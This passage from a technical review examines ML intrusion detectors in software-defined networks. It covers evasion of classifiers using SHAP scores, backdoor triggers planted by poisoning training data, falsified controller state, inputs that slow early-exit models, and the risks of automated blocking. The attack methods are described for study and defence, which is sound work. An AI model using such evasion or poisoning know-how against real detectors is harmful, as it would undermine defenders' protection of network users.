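The same calculation gives an average of about 56 per cent across all 15 models. This matches the figure in the paper's main text, but the abstract gives 41 per cent.

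Robustness to unfamiliar attacks does not guarantee robustness to deliberately altered ones. Random forests did best on unfamiliar attack families, but here the random forest missed far more altered attacks than LightGBM, which also consists of decision trees. The ranking might change with a different substitute model. Success also depended on the evasion method, and the three most effective methods had median success rates of 82 to 88 per cent. None of the 15 models was a transformer. Alatawi altered normalised feature vectors and describes the results as an analysis of features rather than a demonstration with packets.

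### Explanations that help attackers

SHAP, a common tool for explaining why a detector flagged a flow, scores each input feature by its contribution to the verdict. In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores would help an attacker evade a convolutional network trained on InSDN. The network used six header and timing features from each of a flow's first 10 packets, and had an F1 score of 99.96 per cent.

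The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 100 malicious flows, then used them to choose which feature to change in 100 others. Changing one header field in one packet per flow made 94 of the 100 pass as benign. When the researchers instead chose up to three features at random and tried them one at a time, 54 of 100 flows passed.

The field was the time-to-live, which limits how many routers a packet can cross. In the packet that mattered most, benign flows usually had a value that never occurred in malicious ones, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the testbed's machines. This is another of the shortcuts that make InSDN easy. A detector trained on more varied traffic might not have this weakness.

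A sender can set the time-to-live, so changing it is more realistic than most changes to feature vectors. However, Mangiacapre and colleagues edited recorded values and sent no packets. Some of the successful random changes affected the second packet, which in a TCP connection comes from the machine under attack. Their procedure also checked the model's classification after each small change, and a real attacker would need similar feedback. Restricting access to explanations doesn't reduce accuracy or add latency, but secrecy alone would probably give weak protection, given the 54 per cent figure for random changes.

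### Reported robustness of a transformer

Cheng reports how the transformer that treats each feature of a flow as a token performed under two standard white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. When the attacks changed each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range, accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to 90 per cent under FGSM and 85 per cent under PGD. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, raised accuracy under FGSM to 95 per cent.

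It is doubtful that Cheng measured all of this. The abstract describes the robustness findings as "drawn from trends in vision models", while the body presents them as results of Cheng's own experiments. The figures also conflict. Cheng writes that 45 per cent of previously detected attacks escaped under FGSM, which would leave a recall of about 54 per cent, but also writes that the model still detected more than 90 per cent of intrusions. If 13 per cent of the flows were attacks, as the paper states for this dataset, missing 45 per cent of them would lower accuracy only to about 93 per cent, not 90.

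The paper also describes a transfer test, in which examples created to fool a different neural network lowered the transformer's ranking score (the chance of scoring a random attack above a random benign flow) from 99.5 to 97.4 per cent. The doubts about the paper's other figures apply here too, though the small drop would be encouraging if these figures were reliable. Attention would not obviously protect a model, because an attacker can calculate gradients through a transformer as through any other neural network.

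### Adversarial training and ensembles

In Alatawi's experiments, adversarial training cut the average evasion success rate from 56 to 25 per cent. An ensemble of nine ordinary models helped much less. Depending on how it combined their predictions, 52 to 60 per cent of altered attacks still evaded detection, about twice the share that evaded LightGBM alone. The models had similar weaknesses, so the majority was often wrong. The ensemble also has to run nine models for each flow, which makes it a poor choice for a busy controller.

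An ensemble of LightGBM models with adversarial training did best, with an attack success rate of 3 per cent, although one attack method succeeded 27 per cent of the time. The training and test examples came from the same eight methods, applied to the same substitute model. Each method leaves a recognisable pattern, since a separate classifier could identify with 97 per cent accuracy which one had altered a record. The ensemble may therefore have learned those patterns rather than become harder to fool in general. A stronger test would let the attacker adapt to the defended model, as Ennaji and colleagues recommend.

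The effect on legitimate users is also unclear. Alatawi reports a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the benign, attack and altered classes) of 98 per cent for the ensemble. That score is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which would be far too high for automatic blocking. The paper gives no latency figures. Adversarial training alone should not slow a detector, since the model stays the same size, but each model added to an ensemble increases computing time.

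In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) tested an LSTM that looks for false engine and braking data in an SDN-controlled network inside a car. They retrained it on altered examples, leaving out those it already classified confidently. The retrained model had an accuracy of 99.47 per cent on unaltered data and scored at least 98.9 per cent against four white-box attacks. Detection took 1.6 ms on average and mitigation 0.8 ms.

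The test behind these results, which show almost no loss in performance, was probably very small. The recording yielded only 1,894 windows of 10 seconds. One error in 190 windows would give an accuracy of 99.47 per cent, and two would give the lowest score, 98.95 per cent. If the test set was a tenth of the windows, it was too small to reveal a rise of one percentage point in false alarms. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their 10 seconds, which could make a random split unreliable.

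### Hidden triggers in training data

A poisoned model can behave normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors into a fully connected neural network with five hidden layers, trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They did not test a transformer. They assumed an attacker who controls a small part of the training data and has no direct access to the model. The trigger is an unusual value in one or two features, and the model labels malicious flows that carry it as benign.

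The researchers conclude that altering 0.001 per cent of the training data is enough to plant a backdoor, which would be 100 records in a training set of 10 million. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97 per cent, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. For password-guessing attacks, however, altering 0.001 per cent worked only some of the time when the trigger was a single feature.

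| Training data altered | Attacks with the trigger that passed | After repairing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

Timing features made the most effective single triggers, and their success rate averaged over four attack types was close to its maximum even at very low levels of poisoning. Triggers that combined two packet-rate features also worked almost every time at the lowest poisoning level tested. The headline figure therefore holds for only some triggers. Spelter and colleagues changed the features directly, as in most evasion experiments. In real traffic, a longer duration would also lower the packet rate, so it is uncertain how reliably an attacker could produce the trigger with packets.

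Gaining access to the training data is the harder step for an attacker. An outsider can send unusual traffic to a network that retrains its detector on local data, but normally cannot choose how that traffic is labelled. Someone who can edit a shared dataset or influence the labelling process could both add traffic and choose its labels.

To find a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues train a second model of the same design on a small set of trusted data. They then vary one feature at a time in both models and look for features that affect the suspect model differently. The poisoned feature usually ranked first, but in one case it ranked second to a feature that had not been poisoned. An analyst can then remove suspicious records and retrain, or remove the neurons that respond to the trigger and fine-tune the model on clean data.

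The last column of the table shows the results of the second option. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases and, according to Spelter and colleagues, preserved normal accuracy. In the fifth case, 26 per cent of attacks still passed, so operators need to test the repaired model again. The repair is done offline, so it adds no inference latency, but it requires data that the attacker has not touched.

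### Falsified controller state

A detector in SDN often reads flow counters, host locations and the network map from data stores that other controller applications can change. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (Diouf, Ouya and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, describes applications that clear packet counters to hide a denial-of-service attack, as well as compromised switches that misreport their load. A detector that polls those counters could miss the attack even if it correctly classifies the numbers it receives.

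Ujcich, Jero and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Poisoning in Software-Defined Networking*, showed how one application can use another to take actions that the first has no permission to take. For example, an application that is allowed to update host locations but not to install flow rules can record a false location for a server. A trusted routing application will then read the record and send the server's traffic to the wrong place.

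In a test on ONOS, a malicious application altered packet data. The forwarding application then used that data to install a bad rule, which cut off the victim. The controller recorded the forwarding application as the rule's source. An analysis of the applications supplied with ONOS found 11 ways in which false data could lead a trusted application to make a harmful change. None of the applications tested was a machine-learning detector, but a detector that installs blocking rules would be an attractive target because false data could lead it to make harmful changes too.

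Researchers have tested attacks on machine-learning applications in O-RAN, an open design for mobile radio networks. Its controller runs third-party applications that share a database. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) used a malicious application to make small changes to the stored data, which caused a legitimate application's neural network to misclassify it. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) extended the attack to two kinds of stored data, radio spectrograms and performance measurements, and examined the effect on the network. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) considered a similar attack on an anomaly detector and noted that the shared database lacks robust authentication or authorisation.

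An attacker with this kind of access can write the feature values directly and doesn't need packets that would produce them, so the usual objection to feature-vector experiments largely no longer applies. Consistency checks, such as comparing a flow's counters at neighbouring switches, could still catch careless changes, but not an application that alters every copy.

Access control is the main defence. Ujcich and colleagues noted in 2018 that Ryu and Floodlight had no role-based permissions and that ONOS ran without them by default, which is a concern because many detector prototypes use Ryu. Diouf and colleagues cite one permission scheme with a performance overhead below 1 per cent. But permissions only control which applications may write to a data store, and the malicious application in the routing example had that permission.

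ProvSDN, a defence built by Ujcich and colleagues, records which applications contributed to each piece of data, so it can stop a trusted application from using data that a less trusted one has influenced. This raised the average delay for a new flow from 11.7 to 29.5 ms. The increase is about three-quarters of the 24 ms that CALSeq2Seq needs to classify a flow, so using both on every new flow would add a large delay. ProvSDN spent nearly all of its measured processing time checking calls to the controller's internal functions, so it might run faster on a controller that separates applications better.

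ProvSDN can withhold data from the detector, though it does not affect the detector's accuracy on the data it receives. Ujcich and colleagues warn that an untrusted application could write to many records and so prevent trusted applications from reading them. A detector would then lose part of its input, and the operator would have to decide whether to treat missing data as an alarm.

### Inputs that slow the detector

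A transformer with a fixed window normally does the same amount of work for every input, so an attacker cannot slow it by choosing what a window contains. To slow it, they have to send more flows, as in an ordinary flood.

With early exit, difficult inputs pass through more layers than easy ones. Suppose a transformer has four equal layers, and 80 per cent of flows leave after the first while the rest go through all four. The average flow then needs 1.6 layers of computation. If an attacker sent only flows that the model found difficult, each would need four layers, or 2.5 times as much work. A detector running at half its capacity would become overloaded without any increase in the number of flows. The attacker would only need to keep the model uncertain, even if it eventually classified the flows as malicious. The experiments in this section did not measure such an attack.

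Explanations can add a similar load even with a fixed window. Cheng reports reducing the time for a SHAP explanation from 32 to 4.8 ms, which is still four times the 1.2 ms reported for classifying a flow. If the controller generated an explanation for every blocked flow before moving on, an attacker could make each flow that triggered an alarm take five times as long to process. Generating explanations later, on another machine, avoids the problem.

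An operator using early exit can provide enough capacity for every flow to use all the layers, but that removes much of the reason for using early exit. The operator can instead limit the time for each flow and accept the model's best guess when time runs out, but an attacker may be able to use the extra mistakes on difficult flows to evade detection.

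## Automated blocking and evidence from operating networks

A detector labels a flow as malicious but does not specify what the controller should block. The controller could drop that flow, all traffic from the source to one service, everything from the source address, or everything that enters through one switch port. Depending on that choice, a false alarm can delay one person by a few seconds or disconnect a whole office.

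### One false alarm on a shared address

Suppose 200 people in an office share one IP address. The detector wrongly flags one person's connection to a web server, and the controller installs a blocking rule that lasts 120 seconds, the same duration as the port blocks in IZTSDN.

A per-flow rule matches both addresses, both ports and the protocol, so it breaks only one connection. The browser usually tries again from a new source port, which the rule does not match, and the page may load after a few seconds. A per-host rule matches only the source address. It overrides the forwarding rules, so it also stops calls and downloads already in progress. In the table, each person is assumed to open a new connection every 10 seconds.

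| | Per-flow rule | Per-host rule |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1 | 200 |
| New connections that fail, besides retries | 0 | 2,400 |
| Total service lost | At most 2 minutes, on one connection | 400 minutes, on all connections |

The office opens 20 flows a second. With a false-alarm rate of 0.04 per cent and independent errors, the detector wrongly flags a flow about every 125 seconds. Per-host rules would keep the office offline about half the time. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent, the next false alarm would come about two seconds after each rule expired, and the office would be offline 98 per cent of the time.

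Per-flow blocking works badly against some real attacks. If a flood opens 100 new flows a second, the switch needs 100 new rules a second and holds 12,000 in its table, and each rule arrives too late to stop the packet that triggered it. A rule that matches the source address, the server's address and the server's port is a reasonable compromise, because it stops the flood with one entry and still lets everyone in the office reach other services.

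A public address can have many more users than this. Internet providers that don't have enough addresses put many customers behind each one, a practice called carrier-grade address translation. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, reports that hundreds or even thousands of people can share an address, especially in Africa and parts of Asia. The study used data from Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for websites.

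On average, bots sent 7 per cent of the requests from these shared addresses and 13.1 per cent of those from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many users' traffic counts towards one limit. They also trained a classifier that recognises shared addresses with 98 per cent accuracy. A controller could use the classifier's output to avoid per-host rules for shared addresses, where they would do the most damage.

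### Forged source addresses

Even a perfect detector will flag a victim whose address an attacker has forged. If a rule blocks each flagged host for 120 seconds, the attacker could keep the victim offline indefinitely by sending one short burst of forged packets every two minutes.

The controller can make this harder by checking where packets enter the network. An OpenFlow rule can match the switch port as well as the source address, so a block on forged packets arriving at port 7 would not affect the real host on port 3. This fails if the forged packets and the real host's traffic arrive at the same port. The controller could also reserve per-host blocks for addresses that have completed a TCP handshake, since a sender who forges an address normally does not receive the replies needed to complete one. Floods of UDP packets or TCP connection requests do not complete a handshake, so they would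 need a narrower response than a per-host block.

### How xNIDS turns an explanation into a rule

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, tried to choose the scope of a rule from the reasons for a detector's verdict. Their system works with an existing neural detector and first looks for the earlier packets or records that influenced its score. It doubles or halves the length of the history and checks whether the score stays within 0.01 of the original. Where the data allow, it then removes the inputs from one host or protocol at a time to find out which ones matter.

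Next, xNIDS makes slightly altered copies of the remaining inputs, with more copies of recent inputs than of old ones, and records the detector's score for each copy. It fits a linear model to those scores by minimising

(1/2*n*)‖*y* − *h*‖² + (1 − *α*)*λ* Σₖ √*p*ₖ ‖*β*ₖ‖ + *αλ* Σⱼ |*βⱼ*|

Here *n* is the number of copies, *y* the detector's scores and *h* the linear model's predictions. The first term keeps the predictions close to the scores. The second pushes the coefficients *β*ₖ of whole groups of features, such as the fields of a TCP header, to zero; *p*ₖ is the size of group *k*. The third does the same for single features. With the chosen settings (*α* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.2), the group penalty has a weight of 0.19 and the single-feature penalty 0.01. The features with the largest remaining coefficients form the explanation.

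xNIDS chooses the scope of a block by counting how many of the relevant packets share an address, a port or a protocol. If the largest count is for a port or protocol, it treats the attack as coming from several hosts and writes a rule for each host's flows. If the largest count is for an address, xNIDS blocks the host when the explanation includes several ports or protocols; otherwise, it blocks only the flow. The operator can exempt critical services and choose one of three strategies. "Passive" turns every host block into a flow block, "aggressive" turns every flow block into a host block, and "assertive" leaves the scope unchanged.

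The published example rules are broader than their labels suggest. The "per-flow" rule against a flood of connection requests matches the source, the target and the TCP flag, but no port numbers, and has a timeout of 6,000. If the timeout is in seconds, as in OpenFlow, the rule would stop everyone sharing the source address from opening a new TCP connection to the target for 100 minutes.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanations on four neural detectors, none of them a transformer. When they neutralised the features that xNIDS ranked highest, the detectors' accuracy fell faster than when they used the rankings from any of five other explanation methods, so the xNIDS ranking probably reflects what the detectors used. They tested the rules on two recorded datasets. The table gives average block rates, except where it gives a limit.

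| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked | Benign traffic blocked | Benign traffic blocked after correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 74.3% | 0.3% | Under 0.04% |
| Assertive | 95.7% | 1.5% | Under 0.04% |
| Aggressive | 97.3% | Higher, no average given | Up to 0.2% |

The aggressive strategy caught only 1.6 percentage points more malicious traffic than the assertive one, and Wei and colleagues advise against using it except during intense attacks.

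The results in the last column depend largely on the corrections. Before these were made, the rules dropped 216,358 of the 219,003 benign samples that the detector had flagged, or 98.8 per cent, so the explanations alone filtered out almost none of the errors. About 63 per cent of those samples came from infected hosts that were also sending normal traffic, and narrower rules let all of them through. The other corrections relied on retraining with extra data, which is possible only after someone has found the false alarms.

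Speed is another limitation. More than 90 per cent of explanations took less than 600 ms, and writing a rule took about 25 ms more. At a total of 625 ms per alarm, about 26 times the 24 ms CALSeq2Seq takes to reach a verdict, a single process could explain fewer than two alarms a second. During a flood, a controller would therefore have to group alarms and explain one from each group.

### Later work on explanations and rules

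*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a system that explains alerts to the analysts who review them. EXP-SEC isolates the packets or flow that probably caused an alert, then translates the important features into terms an analyst would use. It also lets feature groups overlap. It did better than xNIDS on measures that take groups into account and about the same on conventional ones. Both kinds of measure compare explanations with the detector's behaviour and do not test whether analysts make better decisions.

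*IDSForge* (2026) instead uses the rules themselves as the detector. It trains an autoencoder on benign traffic and converts the learned boundaries into plain-text rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. The rules added a median of 3.1 microseconds per packet. An operator can delete a faulty rule without retraining, and the system regenerates the model and rules when confirmed false alarms pass a threshold. This makes mistakes easier to undo, but the reported results cover detection and speed, not the effect of blocking on users. Of the work discussed here, xNIDS has the most detailed measurements of that effect.

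### How blocking changes what the detector receives

Recorded traffic cannot show how users and their computers react to a block. On a live network, a blocked computer repeats its requests, so the counter on the drop rule keeps rising while no replies come back. A polling detector could easily misclassify this as a scan or a flood. If the controller then renews the block, one false alarm can keep a harmless computer blocked for as long as it keeps retrying.

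Wei and colleagues found a related error, which they call "disturbed benign", in which legitimate hosts trigger false alarms because their traffic has been disrupted. This was the hardest kind of error to correct. Retraining cut the benign samples blocked for this reason by only 65 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for unfamiliar benign traffic. They did not test disruption caused by the rules themselves.

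Blocking can also cause errors in the labels used for later training. Once a flow is blocked, the controller can't observe how it would have continued, so a false alarm may stay in the records as an attack. Attacks are also sometimes recorded as benign. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre (a team that reviews alerts), describes tickets that analysts closed as benign because a security control had already dropped the traffic. A model trained on those labels could learn to allow the same traffic.

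To limit these effects, the controller can mark every flow that a blocking rule has affected and keep it out of the detector's input and training data. It can also let a small random sample of flagged flows through at a low rate, which shows how often the detector is wrong but lets some attack traffic in.

### A classifier failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare uses machine learning to score each web request for signs that a bot sent it, and its customers can block requests based on the score. According to Giotsas and Fayed, the models are boosted decision trees. They sit in the path of live traffic, though not in an SDN controller, and Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail what happened when they failed on 18 November 2025.

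A change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled the classifier's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer proxy software failed closed, crashing and returning error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score then blocked many real visitors, while the others noticed nothing.

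The older proxy returned a number when it should have returned no verdict, and the blocking rules acted on that number, so the proxy neither failed open nor failed closed. A controller can avoid this error by storing "no verdict" as a separate value that no blocking rule matches.

The fault was also hard to diagnose because the system generated a new file every five minutes, and at first some were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. In SDN, the same mistake could lead an operator to tighten the blocking that was causing the outage. The main disruption lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC.

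Cloudflare (2026) later described its repairs. New configurations now go to a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if health checks fail. If the classifier cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, it fails open. For other products, Cloudflare decided case by case whether reduced protection was better than no service. Engineers designed these measures around known failures, and Cloudflare did not report measurements of how well they work.

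### Comparing the safeguards

Each safeguard in the table limits the damage from a different failure. The evidence that they work is mostly indirect, because none of the studies discussed here compared the same detector with and without the safeguards on a live network.

| Safeguard | Failure it contains | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation without enforcement | A model that misjudges local traffic | Cannot reveal the effects of blocking | Poor results on unfamiliar networks show the need |
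| Rate limit before a block | Complete loss of service after a false alarm | Shared addresses reach the limit first | Cloudflare's traffic data confirm the weakness |
| Expiring rule | A wrong block that nobody removes | The attack can resume, and new false alarms can renew the block | OpenFlow switches enforce timeouts themselves |
| Protected addresses | Loss of essential services | Attackers can forge these addresses | Part of xNIDS, with no separate test |
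| Cap on rules per minute | A detector that suddenly flags everything | Too few rules for a distributed attack | Cloudflare's outage shows the failure, but not that a cap works |
| Time limit on inference | A slow or hung model | Needs a default for flows without a verdict | Queueing calculations and delays measured on Ryu |
| Planned fail-open or fail-closed default | Accidental behaviour when the detector stops | Either choice causes some harm | Cloudflare's outage and repairs |

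The easiest way to start is to run the system without blocking any traffic. The controller logs the rules it would have installed, and the operator counts the legitimate users each rule would have affected. One day of logs is not enough if backups or payroll jobs run weekly or monthly.

Rate limits need to allow for shared addresses. Five new connections a second is generous for one person, but an office of 200 people sharing one address might open 20 a second, and three-quarters of those attempts would fail. The operator could set a higher limit for known shared addresses or apply the limit only to the service under attack.

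The cap on new rules and the rule timeout together limit how many blocks can be active at once. At 10 rules a minute and 120 seconds per rule, the maximum is 20. This limits the damage from a broken detector, but in a flood from 1,000 addresses, per-host rules could block only 20 sources at a time. When the controller reaches the cap, it should alert the operator and fall back on a broader measure, such as a rate limit in front of the target.

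A time limit can affect many flows even when the model is working normally. In the simple queueing model, a detector that handles 42 flows a second takes longer than 100 ms for 4 per cent of flows when 10 arrive each second. The share rises to 30 per cent at 30 arrivals a second, assuming the model still finishes the late ones. On Ryu, the timer must run outside the thread that runs the model, or it cannot go off until the model finishes.

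Whether a detector should fail open or closed depends on what the network protects. Failing open suits a public website, where a missed bot usually does less harm than an outage. Failing closed may suit a small group of industrial controllers that rarely need new connections. An attacker who saturates the detector can get an intrusion through if it fails open, or cut off legitimate users if it fails closed.

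### Human approval

An operator could require a person to approve each block, but many teams do not have time. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep up. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 alerts would take 25 hours of work. Approval also delays each block, so it suits slow attacks better than floods.

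Analysts can also follow bad advice. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* on the Russian site SecurityLab, claims that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them an item was safe. The claim probably comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. In that trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside analysts sorted reported emails into malicious and non-malicious. One group received an AI agent's verdicts with short explanations, and a control group worked without the agent.

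The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's set of 25 emails included one error of each kind.

| Agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who made the same mistake with the advice | Analysts who made it without the advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious" | 54% | 48% |

The first row supports SecurityLab's claim, though the ratio is 2.7 rather than three. The second row matters more for approving blocks, because it covers analysts reviewing a verdict of "malicious". Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp such verdicts, since the difference of six percentage points was not statistically significant. But with just over 50 analysts in each group, the trial could not rule out an increase of 20 points. More than half of those who received the wrong advice agreed with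 it, so human approval might have stopped fewer than half of the wrongful blocks. Flow records could be harder to judge than emails, because people can read emails.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives a more encouraging example from real operation, in which analysts rejected an AI assistant's verdict of "malicious" on seven tickets. In one, the assistant clearly erred by treating a malware reference in the alert's documentation as evidence about the computer. The other six were judgement calls. Analysts do sometimes overrule an AI, but a count of disagreements leaves out cases where the analyst and the AI were both wrong.

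A language model could review alerts in place of a person. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on 114 alerts. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also dismissed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. Overall recall fell from 53 per cent to between 30 and 37 per cent. If such a model had to approve each block, it would prevent most wrongful blocks but let many attacks continue.

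Security staff often prefer false alarms to missed attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that practitioners mostly wanted a human in the loop and worried more about overreliance on AI than about invented facts. One expert recommended tuning language models towards false positives, because an analyst can discard a false alarm while a missed attack does far more harm. That advice suits a system that only raises alerts, but when the controller blocks traffic automatically, a false alarm cuts off users before anyone can discard it.

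The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that only blocks attacks would therefore probably not have to meet the high-risk requirements in this category, which include human oversight, but one that also manages ordinary traffic might.

### Evidence from operating networks

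Very little public evidence exists about neural detectors that control production SDNs. None of the studies discussed here reports how often such a detector blocked legitimate users, how much it delayed the controller, or how it behaved during a real attack. Some operators may run one without publishing results.

Habib and colleagues help explain the gap. They reviewed 42 attacks on SDN and 45 defences published between 2018 and 2024, and scored 20 attack–defence cases for severity, cost and visibility. They found that large suppliers, including Cisco, Huawei and Juniper, rely on internal security assessments that outsiders cannot inspect, and that public vulnerability databases omit many serious SDN attacks. Their scores help operators compare risks but do not measure how defences performed in use.

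According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63 per cent of practitioners in a survey of 536 IT and security professionals reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, and false positives were among the main complaints. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, published in its *Chapter 3*, 74 per cent of respondents said they were limiting AI's freedom to act until its explanations improved, although 89 per cent said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Both surveys cover security AI in general, so they do not measure how often a detector in an SDN would block legitimate traffic.
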